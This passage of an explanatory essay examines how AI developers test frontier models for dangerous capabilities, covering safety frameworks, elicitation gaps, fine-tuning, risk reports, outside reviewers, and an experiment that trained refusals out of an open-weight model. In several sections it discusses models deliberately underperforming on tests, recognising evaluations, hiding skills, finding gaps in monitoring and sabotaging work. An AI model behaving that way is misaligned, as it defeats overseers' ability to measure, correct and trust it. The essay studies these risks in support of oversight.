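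If Anthropic could not show this, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. It expected that there might be a substantial period in which it could not show that a model was close to a threshold but could not rule out the danger either. During that period, it would pay for stronger safeguards that the model might not need. This possible extra spending is the main drawback of relying on a buffer, which saves the developer money on measurement.

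Anthropic also used an easier test in place of a harder one. Its thresholds for automated AI research concerned models that could replace an entry-level researcher or greatly speed up progress. The company could rule out both by showing that a model could not complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Once a model could do those tasks, the company would start testing for the full threshold, and it aimed to have the next level of security in place or nearly ready by then.

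Anthropic's promise to test its models "routinely" drew criticism because the six-month trigger takes effect only when somebody carries out a preliminary assessment and notices that six months have passed. The company could comply with the text and still begin a full assessment in the eighth month. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the revision read the text as promising a full assessment at least every six months, and a critic accepted that this was surely the intention. The old rule was also flawed, because it measured its three-month interval to the end of the tests, and nobody could be sure how long they would take. Still, the criticism is right, and Anthropic could have addressed it by promising a preliminary assessment every month.

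### The lapses Anthropic admitted

When Anthropic published the new version, it also listed four ways it had fallen short of the old one. Its latest round of tests had finished three days late. It had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without first amending the policy, as one reading of the policy required. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as allowing several attempts and keeping the best, or prompting the model to reason step by step. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the promised sixfold buffer in effective compute.

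Anthropic explained that the three-day delay had let its teams improve their elicitation, and that it was moving to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation". The missing techniques matter much more than a delay of three days, but they only partly support the longer interval. More time helps with slow work such as building tools and reading transcripts. But asking a model to reason step by step takes very little time, and researchers had known of its benefits for years, so a shortage of time is a weak excuse for leaving it out. A longer interval won't stop a team from forgetting such easy steps, although Anthropic did begin tracking these omissions systematically.

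Anthropic's failure to establish the buffer is a problem for anyone who would rely on a buffer instead of fine-tuning. Anthropic had promised a specific figure, then found that its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough estimates, and thought the risk minimal because abilities were rising fairly smoothly with scale. The second version of its policy replaces the sixfold figure with informal forecasts of future scores and "headroom" for the possibility that someone improves a stolen model or one that customers can fine-tune. Anthropic acknowledged that the effects of such improvements were very difficult to estimate.

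The company also wrote that it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. After critics questioned this, a member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team publicly corrected the claim. The employee wrote that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to have made them cross.

The company said that the scores were about right, while the employee said that they were too low but the decision was sound. The employee's defence is reasonable as long as the estimate of the model's distance from the threshold does not come only from the tests that were too weak. If a model scores 10% and nobody knows whether better elicitation would add 15 points or 60, the low score is not evidence that the threshold is far away. The developer needs other evidence, such as results from better-tested models of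 similar strength.

The employee was probably right about the models of 2024. Six months later, OpenAI reported that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI was judging its own products, and its tests could have had similar faults, but they covered newer models and still put them below the level of severe risk.

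### OpenAI's second version

Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI tests a model when it plans to deploy it, instead of whenever effective compute doubles. The framework covers every frontier model OpenAI intends to release, and AI agents that substantially advance the state of the art even if only its own staff use them. It also covers minor updates that turn out unexpectedly strong, and changes in how people can use an existing model. One such change is letting customers fine-tune a model, which gives attackers a new way to bring out hidden skills. If forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development, OpenAI will also test a suitable checkpoint.

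OpenAI runs each covered model through "scalable evaluations", automated tests of proxies for a dangerous capability, and sets an "indicative threshold" for each test in advance. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the results and can either decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or ask for a deeper study. Each danger has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High needs strong safeguards before release, and one at Critical needs them even during development.

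OpenAI commits to approximating what an attacker could get out of the model it plans to deploy. It tests with the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolding available. The only example it gives of testing with fine-tuning is for a model whose weights it will release. This makes some sense if customers can reach its other models only through OpenAI's own service.

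But OpenAI also uses the test result to help decide how well it must protect the weights. A model that seems to fall short of High does not trigger the corresponding security controls. If the company leaves out fine-tuning because it expects to keep the weights safe, its reasoning is circular. Neither OpenAI's 2023 framework nor the second version of Anthropic's had this problem. The latter assumed from the start that the weights would be stolen.

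OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on the abilities that may emerge in use. It promises to take this uncertainty into account and to watch for better techniques. If a model may be sandbagging, the company will find a method that overcomes it or assume a conservative upper bound. If a model looks likely to cross a threshold, work on safeguards starts before the formal decision. But the framework puts no number on the allowance for better elicitation, so an outsider can't tell whether it is five points or 40.

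### Google DeepMind's version 3.1

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's framework ties the full assessment to release even more closely. The company carries one out before it first deploys a new frontier model externally. It may skip the assessment for a small, low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. Versions from the same foundational training run count as one model, so an update does not automatically need a full assessment.

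Google DeepMind gives updates a lighter check, usually when a post-training run finishes. Staff look at the new version's origins, size and scores on general benchmarks, and may run shortened early-warning evaluations. A full assessment follows only if the version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and the company also believes that the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. This last condition reflects the argument from distance, because a large improvement in a model that is still far from danger does not require a full assessment.

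The check could miss a narrow improvement, such as a model becoming much better at hacking while its general scores barely move. The shortened evaluations that would reveal this are optional. Committing to run the automated hacking and biology tests on every new version would take little effort and remove most of the problem.

Version 3.1 mentions fine-tuning only once, as "safety fine-tuning", a way to make a model safer. To find out what a model can do, Google DeepMind seeks to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations", where inference compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task. "Other augmentations" could include targeted fine-tuning, but the company has not committed to it.

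The company also recognises that others may work much harder to bring out a model's abilities than it does when assessing risk, and concludes that its tests need to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, because it does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into that than it does. It can therefore judge that danger partly by how much its models are speeding up its own work. The exception is sensible, but in biology and cyberattacks an outsider might well get more out of a model than the testers did.

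The alert threshold is supposed to cover that difference. If progress speeds up and the buffer looks too small, Google DeepMind may test more often or move the alert threshold. But it says it sets alert thresholds only "marginally earlier" than the capability thresholds, and it explains them mainly by the speed of progress between assessments. In the puzzle example, a developer that tested a helpful-only model every six months would need a buffer of 30 points, only half of which would cover progress. A marginal buffer is hard to reconcile with a method that leaves out fine-tuning and relies on the buffer to compensate. The framework also gives no figures, so outsiders can't check whether an adjusted threshold is stricter or looser than before.

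Google reports its results separately for each model. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers four domains: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation. It also includes an exploratory approach to misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

### What companies reported in 2026

The system cards that companies publish with new models describe how they test them, and Anthropic's include tests of helpful-only versions. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself. The helpful-only version was well below the ability required, and the fully trained version refused. Anthropic also used a helpful-only version in the corresponding test of Claude Mythos 5.1.

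The same model can underlie more than one release. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, are the same model with different safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested that model before release. One of Anthropic's automated tests asked models to rediscover 1,829 published software flaws. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, found 81.3%. A test like this suits frequent checks because developers can run it on every new version at modest cost.

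Testers do not always see the version that customers get. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR examined an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released model. Testing a stronger version errs on the side of caution, but METR's result would have been less reassuring if the early version had been weaker.

Testing biology took far more labour. Mowshowitz quotes the Mythos 5.2 card on an exercise in which experts had 16 hours to complete a task with the model's help. On a task about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants thought the work would have been impossible in that time without the model, as did 14 of 16 on a task about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. However, no submission scored above three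 out of ten for feasibility.

The participants also ran into significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to its products and tools and not necessarily to the model. This is an ordinary elicitation gap. An attacker with better software might have got further, so the feasibility scores could be too low. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the higher of the company's two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, but was not convinced that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

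*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the previous model, similarly found it unlikely that the model had crossed that threshold. But the decision depended heavily on slow, subjective judgements by a few experts, and one of the automated tests may have suffered from poor elicitation, though this could not be confirmed without more information. The review also raised concerns that Anthropic had not asked outsiders for even a preliminary assessment of these capabilities. Automated tests are meant to reduce the need for expert judgement, but in biology they do not yet seem good enough to do so.

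Developers can also save work by comparing a new model with an earlier one, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* describes how Anthropic relied on this for Opus 5. Where Mythos 5 had stayed below a threshold, Anthropic judged Opus 5 to be about as capable and therefore also below it. Like G42's rule, this method depends on how similar the two models are. Mowshowitz thought Opus 5 looked marginally better than Mythos 5 at virology, though weaker at chaining software exploits. If the testers underestimated Mythos 5, the comparison would carry their error over to Opus 5.

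OpenAI's GPT-6.2 shows how much can change in a minor update. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026) reports that the company tested whether its models could exploit recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine. GPT-6.2 Astra ran arbitrary code in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The lighter, cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol reached 50.5%, also well above the earlier flagship. A developer that had waited for a set date, or assumed that a point release was too small to matter, might have missed a gain of about 20 points.

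OpenAI combined its own tests with an evaluation by the security firm Irregular. In that evaluation, Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems, but no model broke into a fully protected target and the 15 hardest challenges went unsolved. OpenAI still placed both models at Critical for cybersecurity, treating test scores as one input to a broader judgement. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model can reach that level either by building working attacks on many well-defended real systems without human help or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack from a general instruction.

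### When the distance runs out

The argument that models are too far below a threshold to need fine-tuning was easiest to make when every model was weak. In cybersecurity, GPT-6.2 has reached Critical, the highest level in OpenAI's framework, so there is no further threshold for it to be safely below. In biology, both models have reached High, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz doubted that they deserved Critical in biology, but was not confident that they didn't. When a model may be that close to a threshold, an error of a few points could change the decision, so the case for leaving out fine-tuning is much weaker.

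Anthropic reported a similar difficulty with AI research in February 2026. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the first of its thresholds for automated research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked. It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. Later that month it replaced the second version of its policy. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, says that under the new policy Anthropic puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on assessing overall risk. A material change still has consequences, because if a new model is "significantly more capable", the company must discuss how it affects the previous risk report.

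## The case for not resting decisions on capability tests

When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6, it could no longer draw a confident conclusion about automated research. Some researchers expect this problem to become normal and doubt that more frequent tests or better elicitation will fix it. They argue that tests can confirm a dangerous capability but can rarely rule one out, so a developer shouldn't treat a low score as permission to go ahead.

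On this view, the developer still tests the model's capabilities but bases its decisions on a wider argument about risk, which also covers how the model tends to behave, who can use it and what would stop an attack. If the developer can't rule out a capability, it acts as though the model has it. It keeps some safeguards in place whatever the test scores.

### Why a failed test is weak evidence

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) presents the logic most clearly. When a model completes a task, the tester knows for certain that it can do at least that much. If the model fails, the tester knows only that this method did not work and has no principled way to tell whether a better one exists.

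Their main example is CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the tests' buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw. Google researchers then built new scaffolding, and without any change to its weights, the same model exploited 71% of them in one attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

A little probability shows how much depends on elicitation. Suppose experts think there is a 50% chance that a model has some capability, and a model without it never passes the test. Let *e* be the chance that the testers bring the capability out if it is there. After a failed test, the chance that the model has it anyway is

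*(1 − e) / (2 − e)*

If a model has a 50% chance of having a dangerous capability, the weight of a failed test depends on *e*, the probability that the test reveals the capability when the model has it. A failure cuts the chance to about 9% if *e* is 90%, but only to 33% if *e* is 50%. A pass would raise it to 100% in either case. These numbers are invented, and real testers seldom have a good estimate of *e*. Repeating the same test doesn't help much, because testers who overlooked a technique the first time will probably overlook it again.

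A negative result can still be good evidence about misuse, because testers only have to find what human attackers could get out of the model, not everything it could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart therefore accept a negative result as evidence if the testers are better than the attackers at finding ways to misuse the model and making them work. Testers can gain that advantage by using a helpful-only model or by fine-tuning on the dangerous task, which is a point in favour of targeted fine-tuning. But they lose much of the advantage if someone steals or publishes the weights.

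Testers might be able to meet this condition in principle, but Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the tests used in 2024 missed important routes to harm or failed to draw out what models could do.

None of this works for a model that acts on its own against its developer's wishes. Such a model may use its abilities better than any human can elicit them, or it may deliberately underperform on the tests. The tests may also come too late to prevent harm. A developer that finds a dangerous skill after training but before release can still keep the model away from criminals, but a misaligned model could already have done damage during training or internal use.

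Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that a safety buffer will always provide early warning. A buffer relies on easier abilities appearing some time before dangerous ones. If both depend on something else, such as keeping track of a very long task, they could appear together.

Not every company accepts this reasoning. Under Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework, a model that reaches none of the company's capability levels counts as an acceptable risk for further development and release. The company formally assesses the risk that remains after safeguards only once a model reaches one of those levels. A false negative would therefore let a model skip that assessment.

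Barnett and Thiergart admit that they have no adequate replacement for capability tests. They recommend strong protection for model weights, continuous monitoring for misalignment, outside audits, and conservative limits at which a developer must stop until it can make a better case for safety. Those limits still depend on tests, but the developer would stop after a positive result, which is sound, and would not treat a negative result as proof that continuing is safe.

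### Claude Opus 4 and the price of precaution

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its ASL-3 safeguards although it had not determined that the model had crossed the corresponding threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Because of the model's knowledge of these subjects, Anthropic could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. It could still rule out the next level up, so it did not apply ASL-4.

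The safeguards included classifiers, which are automated filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic treated doubt as enough reason to use them, so it did not have to settle exactly how much Opus 4 would help someone build a weapon. It would have made the same decision even if its tests had somewhat understated the model's ability.

A company that takes this kind of precaution loses money and customers. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the biological filters have to block a lot of legitimate work to let almost nothing dangerous through. Biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are, and competitors advertise more permissive models. Amodei thought this was the right choice, but a company with less money or less conviction might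 choose differently.

Precaution is also easier when the safeguards already exist, because a developer that doubts its test results can only fall back on safeguards it is able and willing to use. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry protect model weights to roughly the fourth security level defined by RAND, a research organisation. That level is meant to stop most operations by the leading state hackers. In its own plan, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of request, but does not promise to meet the industry recommendation unilaterally.

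Safeguards that don't depend on a test score can also fail without anyone noticing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. This fault is easier to find than a hidden capability, since a company can check directly whether a filter is running.

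### The third version of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic replaced its testing-based policy with version 3 in February 2026 and published the fourth revision, version 3.4, in July. The company says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. For each threshold, the policy instead describes a "strong argument" that developers should be able to make about safety. The argument can draw on test scores, security, monitoring, restrictions on use and evidence about the model's propensities.

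These arguments go into Risk Reports, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve. Each report covers every model that Anthropic has released to the public. It also covers models that only Anthropic's staff use, if the company has determined that they could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier report. Any internal model that carries out large-scale research fully autonomously is covered automatically.

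The policy contains several deadlines, and three of them happen to be 30 days.

| Event | What follows | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Regular cycle | A Risk Report | Every three to six months |
| Choice of a coverage date, the day the report describes | Publication of that report | No more than 30 days later |
| Public release of a model significantly more capable than those whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public | A published analysis of its risks | At release |
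| Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | A published analysis of its risks | Within 30 days of the determination |
| An outside reviewer receives a Risk Report | Public comments, at Anthropic's request | Within 30 days of receipt |

Under the rule for internal models, the 30 days start when Anthropic determines that a model poses greater risks, and the policy sets no deadline for that decision. If staff use a new model for two months before the decision, the public analysis could arrive three months after they began. The rule also leaves out biology, so an internal model that had improved only at weapons development would not trigger an analysis until its release, even though someone might want to steal it before then.

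Anthropic's policy and its appendices no longer set a test interval measured in compute. The old trigger, a fourfold rise in effective compute, appears only in the changelog entry for version 2.0. The 2023 policy set a schedule for testing. The current policy's three-to-six-month cycle applies instead to reports, which must contain evidence about each model's capabilities and behaviour but need not follow a set schedule of tests.

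Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) illustrates the wider argument. Anthropic published it on 14 August, the full 30 days allowed after its coverage date of 15 July. It included Model 2, an unreleased model that the company had no plans to sell. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

The company's argument for that rating has eight main claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without getting caught. The company also argues that the misalignment it knows about should cause little harm, that undetected severe misalignment is unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage from several kinds of failure. Other claims concern whether the threat models are complete and whether someone could have deliberately engineered a misaligned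 model.

If the company has underestimated its models' abilities, its other claims may still hold, but one fault could undermine several of them. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, describes the company's warning that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. A model that recognises tests could hide a skill in a capability test and behave well in an alignment test. It might also understand how the company monitors it, and so find gaps in the safeguards.

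### A company's own progress as evidence

Google DeepMind may judge its models' ability at AI research partly by how much they speed up its own work, because it doubts that anyone else will try much harder to elicit that ability. Its daily use of the models amounts to a long elicitation exercise on real tasks. If thousands of hours of such use have not sped up its research, that is much better evidence that the models lack the ability than a low score on a short test. The same reasoning would not work for biological weapons, because Google DeepMind isn't trying to build any and so its daily use doesn't test that ability.

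But progress can be a late sign, because a company sees a speedup in its research only after it has happened, and by then the next model may be well under way. The company also has to work out how much of the speedup came from AI rather than from new staff or more chips.

Anthropic uses similar evidence in its threshold for automated research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A "dramatic acceleration" of progress also meets the threshold. Anthropic defines this as a doubling of the rate that is plausibly due in large part to automation and seems likely to lead to further acceleration. For example, if compute and algorithms would each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain would be ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one, for a gain of 81-fold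 (9 × 9).

In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's February claim that the risk from automated research was very low. The staff surveys were weak, and AI could greatly accelerate research before it could automate all of it.

METR then gained much more access when four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the autumn. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, their main estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, read the result alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold,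 though she did not present this as the team's finding.

An estimate of twofold progress is exactly at the policy's threshold, and the range extends well above and below it. The policy also requires judging whether the trend will lead to even greater acceleration, which nobody can determine from a graph of past results. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

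### What an outsider can check

This dispute illustrates the main objection to giving up fixed tests. When Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late in 2024, the lapse was clear because the policy set a deadline. An outsider can still check whether a Risk Report appeared within six months. It is much harder to show that an argument wasn't "strong" enough, or that a company should have noticed sooner that an internal model was more dangerous.

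Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, and thought it ultimately relied on trust. Anthropic can change it at any time, although the board must approve the change and the company must publish it by the day it takes effect. Nathan Calvin objected that version 3 had dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

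In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people are discussing how to verify companies' claims before the companies have made any that outsiders could cleanly confirm or refute. An auditor can confirm that a company tested a model on 40 hacking puzzles on a given date, but no agreed procedure exists for confirming that a model is unlikely to undermine human control.

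The other objection is that the wider argument may still depend on the tests it was supposed to replace. Writing for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

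A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also relied partly on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4 in agreeing with Anthropic. Anthropic's policy allows the case against sabotage to rely heavily on capability limits while the risk is only plausible, but calls for more evidence about monitoring and behaviour as the risk becomes harder to rule out. By October 2026 the models had become far more capable, but METR judged that the other evidence had not strengthened enough to match.

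This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to make decisions without relying on capability tests. As long as the wider argument depends mostly on the model's limited ability, a false negative can still invalidate it. It becomes a real alternative only when its evidence about behaviour and safeguards would persuade a sceptic who assumed that the model was capable of the harm.

### Outside reviewers and access to checkpoints

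Supporters of a wider argument reply that outsiders can judge the argument if the company lets them see the evidence. Anthropic's policy requires outside review when a report covers a model above the automated research threshold and the public version omits information that readers need to assess the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review at any time, and must approve the reviewers. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, have family or romantic ties to its staff, or live with any of them.

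A reviewer's access matters at least as much as these rules. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), including staff interviews and scores for unreleased models. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public can't see it.

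Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its own policy. His argument about speeding up competitors is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement as well as Anthropic's.

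Anthropic went further in October 2026, giving six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, according to Akinai (2026) in the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risk. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

Several of OpenAI's assessors can examine checkpoints as well as finished models. This is valuable because a finished model that behaves well may have learned either good behaviour or how to hide bad behaviour. With checkpoints and training records, an assessor can look for when a behaviour appeared and see what the training was rewarding at the time. As Mowshowitz describes the terms, METR will sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and look for misbehaviour that the company's own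 monitors missed. Apollo will put six people inside OpenAI for four months, partly to assess whether training gave models an incentive to work covertly against the company.

The terms also limit what the public will learn. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this affects its conclusions. Transluce has only six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only in-house.

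Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. Mowshowitz welcomed the assessments but thought they fell well short of this, since the assessors cannot see the company's internal chat and can speak only to certain staff. None of them is responsible for checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, so the assessments do little to answer the objection about broken promises.

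The independence of evaluators is also a problem. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that the company couldn't take away. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) likewise contrasts the arrangement with the independence expected of bank examiners, because access still depends largely on company policy. METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic's reports, which suggests it doesn't simply approve whatever it sees, but it can't compel the company to show it more.

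Barnett and Thiergart wanted auditors to have everything the developer has, including base models, helpful-only models and the ability to fine-tune. They also suggested that auditors test a model before the company does. OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards. These assessments could strengthen the part of the argument that METR found weak at Anthropic, but they are not designed to measure how much a model could help someone build a weapon.

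## How much fine-tuning changes the measured result

Whether a developer can safely skip fine-tuning depends first on how much it raises the score. In the invented hacking test, fine-tuning let the model solve six more of the 40 puzzles, enough to cross the capability threshold. A developer that relies on prompting and scaffolding needs a very wide safety buffer if real gains are usually that large, but loses little by skipping fine-tuning if they are usually a point or two. Published estimates vary a lot, partly because some include every improvement made after pre-training, while others measure only the effect of training on the dangerous task.

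### Early estimates

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure these gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed techniques such as new prompting methods, tools, scaffolding and ways of choosing the best of several answers. Because different techniques help on different tasks, they converted the gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. A technique has a gain of *k* if it makes a model perform as well as one trained with *k* times as much computation but without the technique. Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and some above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run.

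A factor of 5 is large by the standards of the first safety policies. It exceeds the fourfold rise in effective compute that triggered a test at Anthropic in 2023 and would have used up most of the company's sixfold buffer. But Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and a careful tester could apply several of the techniques without fine-tuning.

In 2024, METR tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing a faulty server or answering a science question using the web. The base version, with a few worked examples in its prompt, succeeded 5% of the time. The post-trained version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded 30% of the time with the same simple scaffolding. METR then improved the prompts and tools, and trained a second model on nearly 9,000 human ratings to pick the best of eight proposed actions at every step. Together, these changes raised the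 score only to 38%, and the increase was not statistically significant.

Most of the gain therefore came from OpenAI's ordinary post-training, which taught the model to follow instructions and use tools. METR concluded that testers should give a model this kind of training before evaluating it. It also tentatively concluded that large further gains are hard to get once a company has done this training well. The first conclusion applies mainly to checkpoints from the middle of a training run, since a finished model has already had the training.

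The second is less well supported. METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's commercial service, and it never trained the agent on demonstrations of the tasks. The tasks weren't especially dangerous either, and OpenAI may have left more room for improvement in skills that few customers want. On the other hand, METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so the 5% may be too low and the estimated gain from post-training too high. The experiment provides little evidence of how much targeted fine-tuning would have added.

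### The gpt-oss experiment

In 2025, before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this procedure malicious fine-tuning. They wanted to know how close the model would come to High, the level at which OpenAI requires strong safeguards, and whether it would surpass the open models already available. They left out AI self-improvement because they thought the model was far from High in that area and a little more training was unlikely to change this.

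The researchers imagined a technically skilled attacker who could not build a comparable model from scratch but had good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps a million dollars or more. That budget is a much larger share of the training cost than the 1% in Anthropic's 2023 policy. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the model took 2.1 million chip-hours. If a chip-hour costs two dollars, a million dollars buys 500,000 chip-hours, almost a quarter of the original run.

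Wallace and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to train a near-final checkpoint to stop refusing, rewarding answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its score on a general science benchmark.

For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned, using a mixture of public and in-house questions. Compared with human experts, the model was weakest at finding faults in laboratory procedures, so they had o3, another OpenAI model, insert errors into existing procedures and trained gpt-oss to identify them.

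For cybersecurity, they trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in an environment with a command line and standard hacking tools. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. Because the model could browse the web here too, they blocked sites that held solutions and nearly every page that named a challenge or contained its answer, and they saw no cheating.

They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, which OpenAI had judged below High. They used a helpful-only version of o3 in biology. They used the ordinary version in cybersecurity because it refused only 0.7% of the time.

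### What each step added in biology

The scores below come from Papernotes' online summary of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, except the expert scores, which come from OpenAI's model card and the study itself. All scores are percentages, and each step includes the ones before it.

| Biology test | Original model | Refusals removed | Browsing added | Biology training added | o3, helpful-only with browsing | Expert reference score |
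|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions about biological threats | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 72.0 | about 20 |
| Practical laboratory knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 80 |
| Faults in published procedures | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 54 |
| Faults in unpublished procedures | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 36.4 |

Removing refusals produced by far the largest change, a 62.5-point rise on the long-form test. The original model refused that test's questions about threats and scored zero. The other three tests used innocuous questions that it answered, and their scores changed by between −4 and +0.7 points. The rise on the long-form test therefore probably reflects knowledge that the model already had.

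*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for Llama 3, Meta's family of open models. The helpful-only versions refused far less often but were about as accurate on multiple-choice chemistry questions. Refusals still distort scores on newer models. In a 2026 evaluation, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Opus 4 and GPT 5.4 refused 35% to 90% of the questions on two of its biology tests. Both still outscored a newer, unreleased model on the questions they did answer.

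Browsing added 8.4 points on practical laboratory knowledge and between 0.9 and 4.4 points on the other tests. The final step, training on biology, added between 0.3 and 4.6 points, with an average of about two. Some tests have margins of error several points wide, so part of this gain may be chance. Some of it may also have come from the extra browsing practice the model got in the final run. Taking the most common answer from many attempts did not help.

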